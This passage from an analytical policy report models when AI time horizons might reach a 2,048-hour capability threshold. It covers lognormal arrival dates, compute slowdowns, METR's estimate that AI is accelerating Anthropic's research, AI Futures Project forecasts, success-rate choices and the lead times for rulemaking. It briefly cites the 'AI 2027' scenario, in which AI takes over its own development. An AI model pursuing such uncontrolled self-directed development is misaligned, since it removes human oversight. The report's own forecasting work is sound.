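To compare ways of timing the rule, the government in the illustrative case needs a probability for each possible arrival date. Suppose it uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve, with a 10th percentile of 18 months and a 90th percentile of 35 months.

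The median is the geometric mean of 18 and 35, √630, or about 25 months. In a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are each 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(35/18) / (2 × 1.28), or about 0.26.

| Percentile | Months from December 2026 | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 18 | June 2028 |
| 25th | 21 | September 2028 |
| 50th | 25 | January 2029 |
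| 75th | 30 | June 2029 |
| 90th | 35 | November 2029 |

The trend has a 43% chance of reaching 2,048 hours by December 2028. There is a 10% chance that it gets there before June 2028 and a 10% chance that it takes longer than 35 months. There is about a 96% chance that it takes between 14 and 42 months, the range found earlier by combining both errors.

A lognormal distribution suits this problem because the arrival time can't be negative and its errors multiply. It also gives the same answer whether one describes progress by doubling time or growth rate, because each is a constant divided by the other, so if one is lognormal, both are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses a lognormal distribution for the growth of time horizons, based on METR's doubling time since 2023 and its interval. That interval alone implies a log standard deviation of about 0.10.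 The government's figure of 0.26 is much larger because it also covers the disagreement over which period's pace will continue.

The shape and the percentiles are assumptions. No data set gives the probability that the recent pace will hold. Someone who believed that progress must follow either the fast trend or the slow one would draw two separate humps, near 18 months and near 35, with little in between. The single hump makes more sense if the pace could change along the way. For example, if the first three doublings take 3.6 months each and the last two take seven months each, all five take about 25 months.

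If 3.6 months is the best estimate of the current doubling time, the distribution also leans late, because it gives only a 10% chance of arriving sooner than that pace implies. METR's study of Anthropic points to a further speed-up, which is a reason to think 10% is too low. A government confident in the recent pace could keep the same spread and move the median to 18 months, which would put the 10th and 90th percentiles at 13 and 25 months.

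## What if the trend does not stay exponential?

The arrival-date formula assumes a constant doubling time, but growth could slow if AI companies can no longer expand their computing power so quickly, or speed up as AI systems do more of the research. Either change could push the arrival date in the illustrative case well outside the 18 to 35 months that the two published doubling times imply.

### Why a short record cannot fix the shape

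If the trend line on a logarithmic scale bends upwards instead of staying straight, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which researchers call superexponential growth. If the line bends downwards, each doubling takes longer.

A bend too small to see in past data can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a record covers 18 months and five doublings, and two curves pass through its first and last points on a log scale. One is straight, and the other bends upwards, so that halfway through the record it is a quarter of a doubling below the straight one. That is a 16% difference in the time horizon, far smaller than the measurement error for a system like Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval covered a factor of 12. The gap between the curves is proportional to t(t − 18), where t is the number of months since the record began. Eighteen months after the record ends, the bending curve is two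 doublings above the straight one, a gap eight times as large as at the midpoint.

In the illustrative case, the capability threshold is five doublings away. The straight line reaches it in 18 months and the upward curve in 13. A curve that bends downwards by the same amount flattens out at 1,024 hours after three years and never reaches the threshold.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows the same problem in METR's own results. It reanalyses them with a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty. As models of how ability grows over time, a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off all fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts were very different.

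| Shape | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

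The straight line and the quadratic curve are 10 months apart at one month of work and 31 months apart at 125 years. (The author seems to count a month as about 730 clock hours instead of 167 working hours. With working hours, the straight line would imply a horizon of under an hour in late 2025, when the best systems were at about five.)

The intervals are also too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the calculation treats the human completion times as exactly known. A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the more curved shapes would probably fit the early years badly. The author then refitted all four shapes to the full record, and they still fit about equally well. However, the pace visibly changes around 2024, so no single smooth curve follows the full record well.

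A real bend may also be temporary. Todd gives an example from company revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, which looks like acceleration. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined rate moved towards 10-fold, where it would level off without any change in either company's growth rate.

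Since the record can't settle the shape, a forecaster has to rely on an account of what drives the growth.

### If computing power grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for a slowdown. Time horizons and the computing power AI companies use for research ("compute") both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper models the growth in compute as the cause of the growth in time horizons.

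In the model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, which is the compute used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also take compute. As easy ideas run out, each further improvement in the algorithms takes more experiments. Over time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. That gives

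horizon growth = k × (training compute growth + (λ/β) × experimental compute growth)

where k is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate and k is constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. When compute growth halves, the doubling time doubles.

To check whether k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and one slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, but correcting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute reduced the flattening and raised the explained variation to 95%. The researchers don't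 consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, in which growth continues at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. More distant milestones are delayed longer, because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown.

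In the illustrative case, the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on the pace before it. Suppose that the rate of compute growth, and with it horizon growth, halves in January 2028, 13 months from the start. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the remaining five months of progress take ten months, so the arrival date moves from June to November 2028. At a doubling time of seven months, the remaining 22 months of progress take 44 months, so the trend reaches 2,048 hours after 57 months, in September 2031.

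The forecast assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so more researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so fast that progress accelerates without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their model would stop applying once such a process began. In an appendix, they let labour affect algorithmic progress too. Their result still holds if labour and compute grow at similar rates, but not if AI systems multiply the available labour.

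### If AI speeds up its own development

Time horizons could also grow superexponentially even without faster research. Cotra argues that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long project, and they can nearly always split one that takes years. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan the work and others carry out the pieces, and together they might make progress on projects of any size. The last doublings before 2,048 hours would then come quickly. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

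The stronger evidence for acceleration is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast was also plausible.

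The main public evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

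Much of the acceleration comes from models the public has not seen. Mowshowitz notes that these models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. One could still argue that from released models alone, so a regulator watching public benchmarks would see the change late.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. These findings count against the compute model, in which progress can't double in speed unless compute growth does. They don't refute it, because the model also counts the compute used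 for experiments, and benchmark scores measure something different from time horizons.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR reports that Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts to avoid helping other AI developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

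Cotra explains that doubling the overall pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute supplied a third to a half of past growth and hasn't sped up, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Experiments also need compute, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, she puts the required increase in labour at 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her rough guess to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

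If Cotra is right, research labour at Anthropic has grown much faster than compute, which is when the compute model fails. But her figure depends on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If experiments were the main constraint, explaining the observed speed-up would require an even larger increase in labour, and further gains would be harder to get.

If growth in time horizons speeds up as much as growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores has, and the new pace holds, five doublings will take about nine and a half months instead of 18, and the best system will reach 2,048 hours in late September 2027. The same five doublings would take 14 months with a speed-up of 1.3 and six months with a speed-up of 3.

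### The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, went further and projected the acceleration itself. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues first estimated that the part of METR's speed-up due to AI was 1.7 times the historical pace, roughly the result of attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 to AI. They then used several methods to estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

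| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI systems' judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
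| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The AI Futures Model simulates AI research many times, with different assumptions about how compute, human labour and AI labour contribute to progress. Each run produces a history of speed-ups and an arrival date. The group took the median arrival date of the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because the remaining runs had been accelerating less sharply.

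These methods are less independent than they appear in the table. Most of them rely on METR's estimate, on Anthropic's reports about itself, or on both, so an error in either would shift several dates together. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the filtered model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The runs that survive the filter therefore come from the model's extreme tail, and the group is still trying to work out why the model was wrong. It is reasonable to take the forecasts as evidence that 2027 is a serious possibility for automated research, but not to plan around February or July.

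### How earlier forecasts fared

Cotra's forecast for 2026 became outdated fastest. In January, her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. With ten months left, the horizon would stay under 40 hours only if it took longer than 5.8 months to double. In March, she guessed it would be over 100 hours, more than two and a half times her January 80th percentile.

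Even before Opus 4.6 came out, a change in METR's test suite was enough to move the central projection past Cotra's 80th percentile. On the old suite, extending the trend since 2023 from Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 26 hours at the end of 2026, close to her median. On the new suite, released later in January, the same calculation gives about 45 hours.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Later updates mostly report earlier milestones, so the table below names the milestone for each date.

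| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | matches top experts | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | matches top experts | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | replaces a company's software engineers | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | replaces a company's software engineers | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | replaces a company's software engineers | November 2027 | January 2030 |
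| November 2026 | replaces a company's researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

During 2025, both forecasters moved their dates later, Kokotajlo by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half. Lifland had corrected errors in the group's first model and then built a new one that gave later dates. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

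*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier. Citing METR's new suite and newly measured systems, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that replacing software engineers would require a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, but he lowered that to one year after seeing Opus 4.6. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift. A regulator who sets a capability threshold by judgement should expect to revise it too.

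Newspapers made the shifts in the group's forecast look larger than they were. Several compared the most likely year in the group's 2025 forecast with the median year in its 2026 forecast. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

### What the revisions imply about stated intervals

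Almost none of these dates has arrived, and good forecasters update when they learn something new, so a revised forecast has not necessarily failed. But the size of a revision shows whether the earlier interval was wide enough. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, today's probability is the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should therefore expect at most a one-in-five chance of later raising that to 50% or more.

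*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave ranges as well as medians. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would replace software engineers by June 2027. By November he thought it likely that AI would replace researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. One move of that size could be bad luck. Cotra's January range and the model's 4% were similar misses, but all three reflect the surprising pace of 2026, so they don't count as three separate failures. In August the group said it was somewhat more confident, partly because three ways of estimating the date agreed. These were alternative settings within one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model was right.

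The group did widen its intervals to allow for errors it couldn't identify. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes how Halstead cut the model's probability that AI would replace software engineers by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In the illustrative case, a government could do the same by treating the 10th and 90th percentiles, 18 and 35 months, as the 20th and 80th. The new 10th and 90th percentiles would be about 15 and 42 months.

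Widening the distribution helps if the doubling time is constant but uncertain, and helps much less if the doubling time changes. The wider distribution still gives less than a 1% chance of arrival within nine and a half months, the time implied by METR's estimate for Anthropic. It gives about a 2% chance of arrival after 57 months, the time implied by the compute slowdown. Anyone who takes either argument seriously should assign it a separate probability.

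Suppose the government gives the acceleration a 20% chance, the compute slowdown 10%, and its original distribution the remaining 70%. These weights are a matter of judgement. The chance that the rule is needed before June 2028 rises from 10% to 27%, and the chance that it isn't needed until after November 2029 rises from 10% to 17%. The median hardly moves, but a plan based on it is now much more likely to be badly wrong, whether too early or too late.

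## How far does the date move with the required success rate and the choice of tasks?

Every arrival date in the illustrative case assumes a 50% success rate and tasks like METR's, which are mostly software work that a computer can score. A government could choose a different success rate and different tasks. Requiring 80% success would move the date roughly one to two years later, about as much as the whole disagreement over the doubling time does. Counting the work AI does inside companies, instead of test tasks, could add several more years.

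### The delay from 50% to 80%

At a success rate of 80%, the horizon formula h(1/p − 1)^(1/β) gives h × (1/4)^(1/β), or h × 2^(−2/β), where β is the steepness of the success curve. The 80% horizon is therefore 2/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The trend needs that many extra doublings to reach the same capability threshold, and each takes T months, so

delay = 2T/β

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β was about 1, which gives a delay of two doublings, or 7 months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR measured time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The two differ by a factor of ten, or 3.4 doublings, so β is about 0.6 and the delay is 12 to 24 months.

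For any other success rate p, the delay is (T/β) × log₂(p/(1 − p)). The table uses Opus 4.6's β and, as in the illustrative case, a system with a 50% horizon of 64 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon | Doublings after the 50% date | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 660 hours | −3.4 | 12 months earlier | 24 months earlier |
| 50% | 64 hours | 0 | none | none |
| 80% | 6.2 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
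| 90% | 1.6 hours | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |
| 98% | 6 minutes | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |

The 98% row is the least reliable. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve doesn't allow for that.

If the government wants its rule in force before AI reaches 2,048 hours at an 80% success rate, the trend has 8.4 doublings to go instead of five. AI would reach that level in June 2029 at the fast rate and in November 2031 at the slow one. With the same uncertainty about the pace as before, the chance that it does so by December 2028 falls from 43% to about 2%.

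### Which success rate fits which risk

Someone using AI to break into a computer network can try many times, needs only one success, and can easily tell when an attempt has worked. A rule about that risk should therefore use a success rate below 50%.

Unsupervised work needs a much higher success rate. Suppose a company has an agent carry out a ten-step project, with nobody checking between steps. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole project succeeds only 11% of the time. For the project to succeed half the time, each step must succeed 93% of the time.

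AI research falls between these cases. If an agent writes faster training code, a test run shows whether it works, so researchers can ask for several versions and keep the best. A choice of research direction may take months to check, and an agent that is wrong half the time would waste much of that effort.

Retries help less than they would if attempts were independent. In that case, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success per attempt, so five attempts at 50% each would succeed 97% of the time. An even chance of at least one success in five attempts would require only 13% per attempt, which would bring the date forward by 4.6 doublings, or 17 months at the fast rate.

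But a system that fails a task once will often fail it every time. GPT-5's tasks split evenly into those it always passed, those it always failed and those with mixed results. If it has a 50% chance of passing a mixed task on each attempt, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to 66%, and no number of attempts can raise it past 67%.

Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. So the ability to retry brings the date forward by well under 17 months, and not at all for tasks that the system always fails.

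### METR's tests of its own estimates

The size of the delay depends on β, which is hard to measure. METR found in March 2026 that its software had been fitting curves that were too shallow because it penalized steep slopes. Removing the penalty cut recent systems' estimated 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR then analysed the same data in other reasonable ways. The table shows the effect on the horizons of the newest systems, mostly Opus 4.6, and how much later the 50% date becomes if the doubling time stays the same.

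| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Shift in the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other success curves | up to 35% shorter | up to 100% longer | up to 2–4 months |
| Private tasks only | 40% shorter | somewhat shorter for most recent systems | 3–5 months |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | about 30% shorter (0–60%) | about 20% longer (0–50%) | 2–4 months |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter | little change | 1–2 months |

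Horizon estimates depend heavily on the fitted curve. METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

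The choice of tasks had the largest effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most systems' horizons by only 5–10%. Five research engineering tasks account for almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at one of them, which involves training a small chat model, while Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

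Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, writes that each extra 6 percentage points on METR's task suite roughly doubles a system's horizon. On a suite of 228 tasks, that is about 14 tasks.

These corrections also shrink the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR used four curves to correct Opus 4.6's results for noise in the task lengths. The 50% horizons ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, and the 80% horizons from 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes. The gap was 2.3 to 2.6 doublings instead of 3.4, and the delay was 8 to 9 months at the fast rate or 16 to 18 months at the slow one.

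That is probably a better estimate than 12 to 24 months, though the noise correction is very uncertain. In METR's simulations, adding as much noise as the data contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. But the smaller gap has other support. METR found that the curve that best predicted held-out results gave every system the same β. With that curve and the noise correction, the gap is 2.4 doublings. If all systems share one β, the gap also stays constant over time, so the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon.

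### 80% of which tasks?

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so "80% success at four hours" can mean either 80% on a four-hour task of average difficulty or 80% on a random four-hour task. Jonas Moss compares the two in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

Suppose a system succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks of average difficulty. Half of all four-hour tasks are harder, and it succeeds on 17% of them. The other half are easier by the same amount on the log-odds scale, and it succeeds on 99% of them. Its success rate on a random four-hour task is then 58%. The rate is below 80% because easier tasks can raise it by at most 20 percentage points, while harder ones can lower it by up to 80. At a 50% success rate the gains and losses cancel, so the horizon is the same whether it is defined by tasks of average difficulty or by random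 tasks.

In Moss's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at an 80% success rate is 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but less than a minute on random tasks. METR's figure is 15 minutes. If growth is exponential, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the one-month horizon by 5 months on tasks of average difficulty and by 25 months on random ones.

METR researchers disputed the short horizons. They pointed out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length together, so the curve already reflects the hard ones. Moss conceded that he had wrongly described METR's method as measuring tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also defined over random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the results differed because some tasks have only an estimated length. Moss's model treats the errors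 in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks look more varied than they are.

For the newest system in Moss's original analysis, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5. If the statistician's estimate for that system is also double METR's, the highest of the three estimates is 17 times the lowest, a gap of about four doublings. The choice of method alone can therefore move the date by 15 to 29 months at an 80% success rate. Moss thinks that without better data on how long the tasks take people, any estimate at 80% depends largely on the researcher's starting assumptions.

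### Flat stretches in the scale

Doublings of the horizon can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve that can rise at any speed but never fall, and found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They tested the curve by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results for those families. It beat the straight line on all twelve of their measures.

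Their curve is close to straight outside the flat stretch, so the correction mostly affects older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and hardly changes the horizons of the newest systems. Some of the older systems' corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian's results matter more for the future. METR's 228 tasks stop at about 30 hours, while the illustrative capability threshold is 2,048 hours, and difficulty may not rise steadily between those lengths. The flat stretch in difficulty from 2 to 30 minutes covers 3.9 doublings. If a similar stretch lay between 64 and 2,048 hours, AI would pass through most of the five remaining doublings quickly, and the rule could be needed in well under a year even at a doubling time of seven months. A steep stretch would delay the date.

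The choice of tasks may also affect the apparent speed-up since 2024. Lewis points out that METR's shortest tasks are mostly single actions, while the longer ones string many actions together. A system that completes each action 90% of the time completes ten in a row 35% of the time, while one that completes each action 95% of the time completes ten in a row 60% of the time. A small improvement per action therefore raises the success rate much more on longer tasks. Steady progress would look faster once AI systems had mastered single actions, around 2024.

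Lewis admits that the evidence for this is far from conclusive. Even if he is right, a government should extrapolate from the pace on long tasks rather than return to the seven-month doubling time, because the capability threshold lies among long tasks.

### Other kinds of task

The pace is similar on a different set of tasks, the 17 unusual machine-learning problems in the WeirdML benchmark. Its creator had no money to time people, so four AI models estimated how long a typical researcher would need to reach each of five pass marks. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the 50% horizon grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8).

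Before looking at the models' answers, the creator also made his own estimates of how long people would need for three of the problems, and his were three to eight times shorter than the models'. Rescaling all the human times to match, with the AI systems' results unchanged, shortened the horizons by the same factor and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The trend then reaches 2,048 hours between August 2029 and April 2030, instead of around June 2028 with the models' estimates.

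WeirdML also shows that the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. GPT-5's time horizon was longer at low pass marks than at high ones. A person may need as many hours to reach a low mark through routine coding, which AI does easily, as to reach a high mark that depends on one clever idea.

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference in horizon equals 3.3 doublings, or 12 to 23 months. METR reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, so the same capability threshold would arrive 19 to 24 months later for that work at the fast rate and 37 to 47 months later at the slow one.

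The time-horizon method doesn't suit some kinds of tasks. On video understanding, METR found little relation between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Without a strong relation, a regulator can learn little from a time horizon about which tasks AI can do, so a date based on it is of little use.

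Tasks that need human graders are also hard to date because a few results can show that AI is behind but can't establish a trend, which takes repeated measurements over time. METR's November update included one such task, in which AI systems scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance.

### Horizons inside AI companies

Company data come closer to the work that a rule on automated AI research would cover. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether the company's coding agents had succeeded at tasks from its own researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July across these groups. But researchers had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

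OpenAI published a second post in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They passed 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). So the 50% horizon for unaided work inside OpenAI was probably around two to four hours, far below the 64 hours of the illustrative case.

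Naam compares benchmark projections with figures from OpenAI's posts and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He estimates that on 1 September 2026 the best systems should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He gets smaller ratios, 33 and 41, when he compares each company's data with the projection for the same model. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

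A factor of 33 is about five doublings, the same number that remain in the illustrative case. If a government required 2,048 hours of real company work at an 80% success rate, and the gap stayed constant, the gap alone would add 18 to 35 months. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, the delay would be longer.

Naam's critics object that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong basis for his projections. He converts each model's score on the index into a METR horizon, so the 26.7 hours is an estimate. Extending Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon at 3.6 months per doubling gives only about 4.4 hours by September. That would reduce the gap with OpenAI's internal figure from a factor of 133 to about 22, which is still large, though the newest systems may have improved faster than this trend.

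Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has published less detail. If Anthropic's models set the benchmark record, comparing that record with work inside OpenAI and Google would exaggerate the gap. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they compare like with like.

The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers give to agents may be impossible, because the request rests on a mistake or the necessary data don't exist. Such tasks could greatly shorten the horizon at high success rates. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With the β of Opus 4.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to a tenth of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. If more than 20% of requests are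 impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

The human times may not be comparable either, since METR's are for newcomers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, a 12-minute task could take a newcomer 1 to 3.5 hours, based on the difference METR measured on its own code. Combined with even a modest share of impossible requests, this could account for most of the 33-fold gap. Naam is right that company work is harder for AI than tests are, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to use as a fixed number in a date calculation.

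The table shows when the trend reaches 2,048 hours under four definitions, with the last one taking Naam's 33-fold gap at face value.

| What must reach 2,048 hours | Doublings left | Doubling time 3.6 months | Doubling time 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on test tasks | 5 | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| 80% horizon on test tasks, corrected for noise | 7.5 | March 2029 | May 2031 |
| 80% horizon on test tasks, as measured | 8.4 | June 2029 | November 2031 |
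| 80% horizon on company work | 13.4 | December 2030 | October 2034 |

The last row would be a poor basis for a rule on automated AI research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. By Naam's figures, its agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Both can be true because researchers steer the agents, correct them and discard the failures. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic also came while people supervised the work. AI can therefore speed up research long before it works reliably alone, so a government worried about that speed-up should use the 50% horizon. Rules on agents that act without supervision can reasonably use the later dates.

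## How long does a rule take to make, and when must work on it start?

A government has to start work on a rule well before the arrival date. The **lead time** is the number of months from starting work on a rule to having it in force. Subtracting the lead time from the arrival date gives the **start-by date**. In the illustrative case, with a lead time of 24 months, the start-by date was June 2026 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and is November 2027 if it is seven months. The 24 months is an assumption, and real lead times vary. California brought an AI safety law into force within a year of its introduction, while parts of the EU's AI Act will take more than seven years.

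### What the lead time includes

Making a rule involves up to five stages. Officials draft it, a legislature passes it, standards bodies or agencies write the technical detail, the government sets up a body to enforce it, and firms get a grace period to prepare. Some stages can overlap, so the lead time is usually shorter than the sum of the stages. New York, for instance, built its enforcement office during the grace period.

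Official records tend to understate the lead time because they start when a bill is published, after most of the drafting. The European Commission set out its plans for AI regulation in a white paper in February 2020, 14 months before it proposed the AI Act. EU laws also "enter into force" before most of their duties apply, so the lead times below run until firms must comply.

### The EU AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then amended it, adding a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

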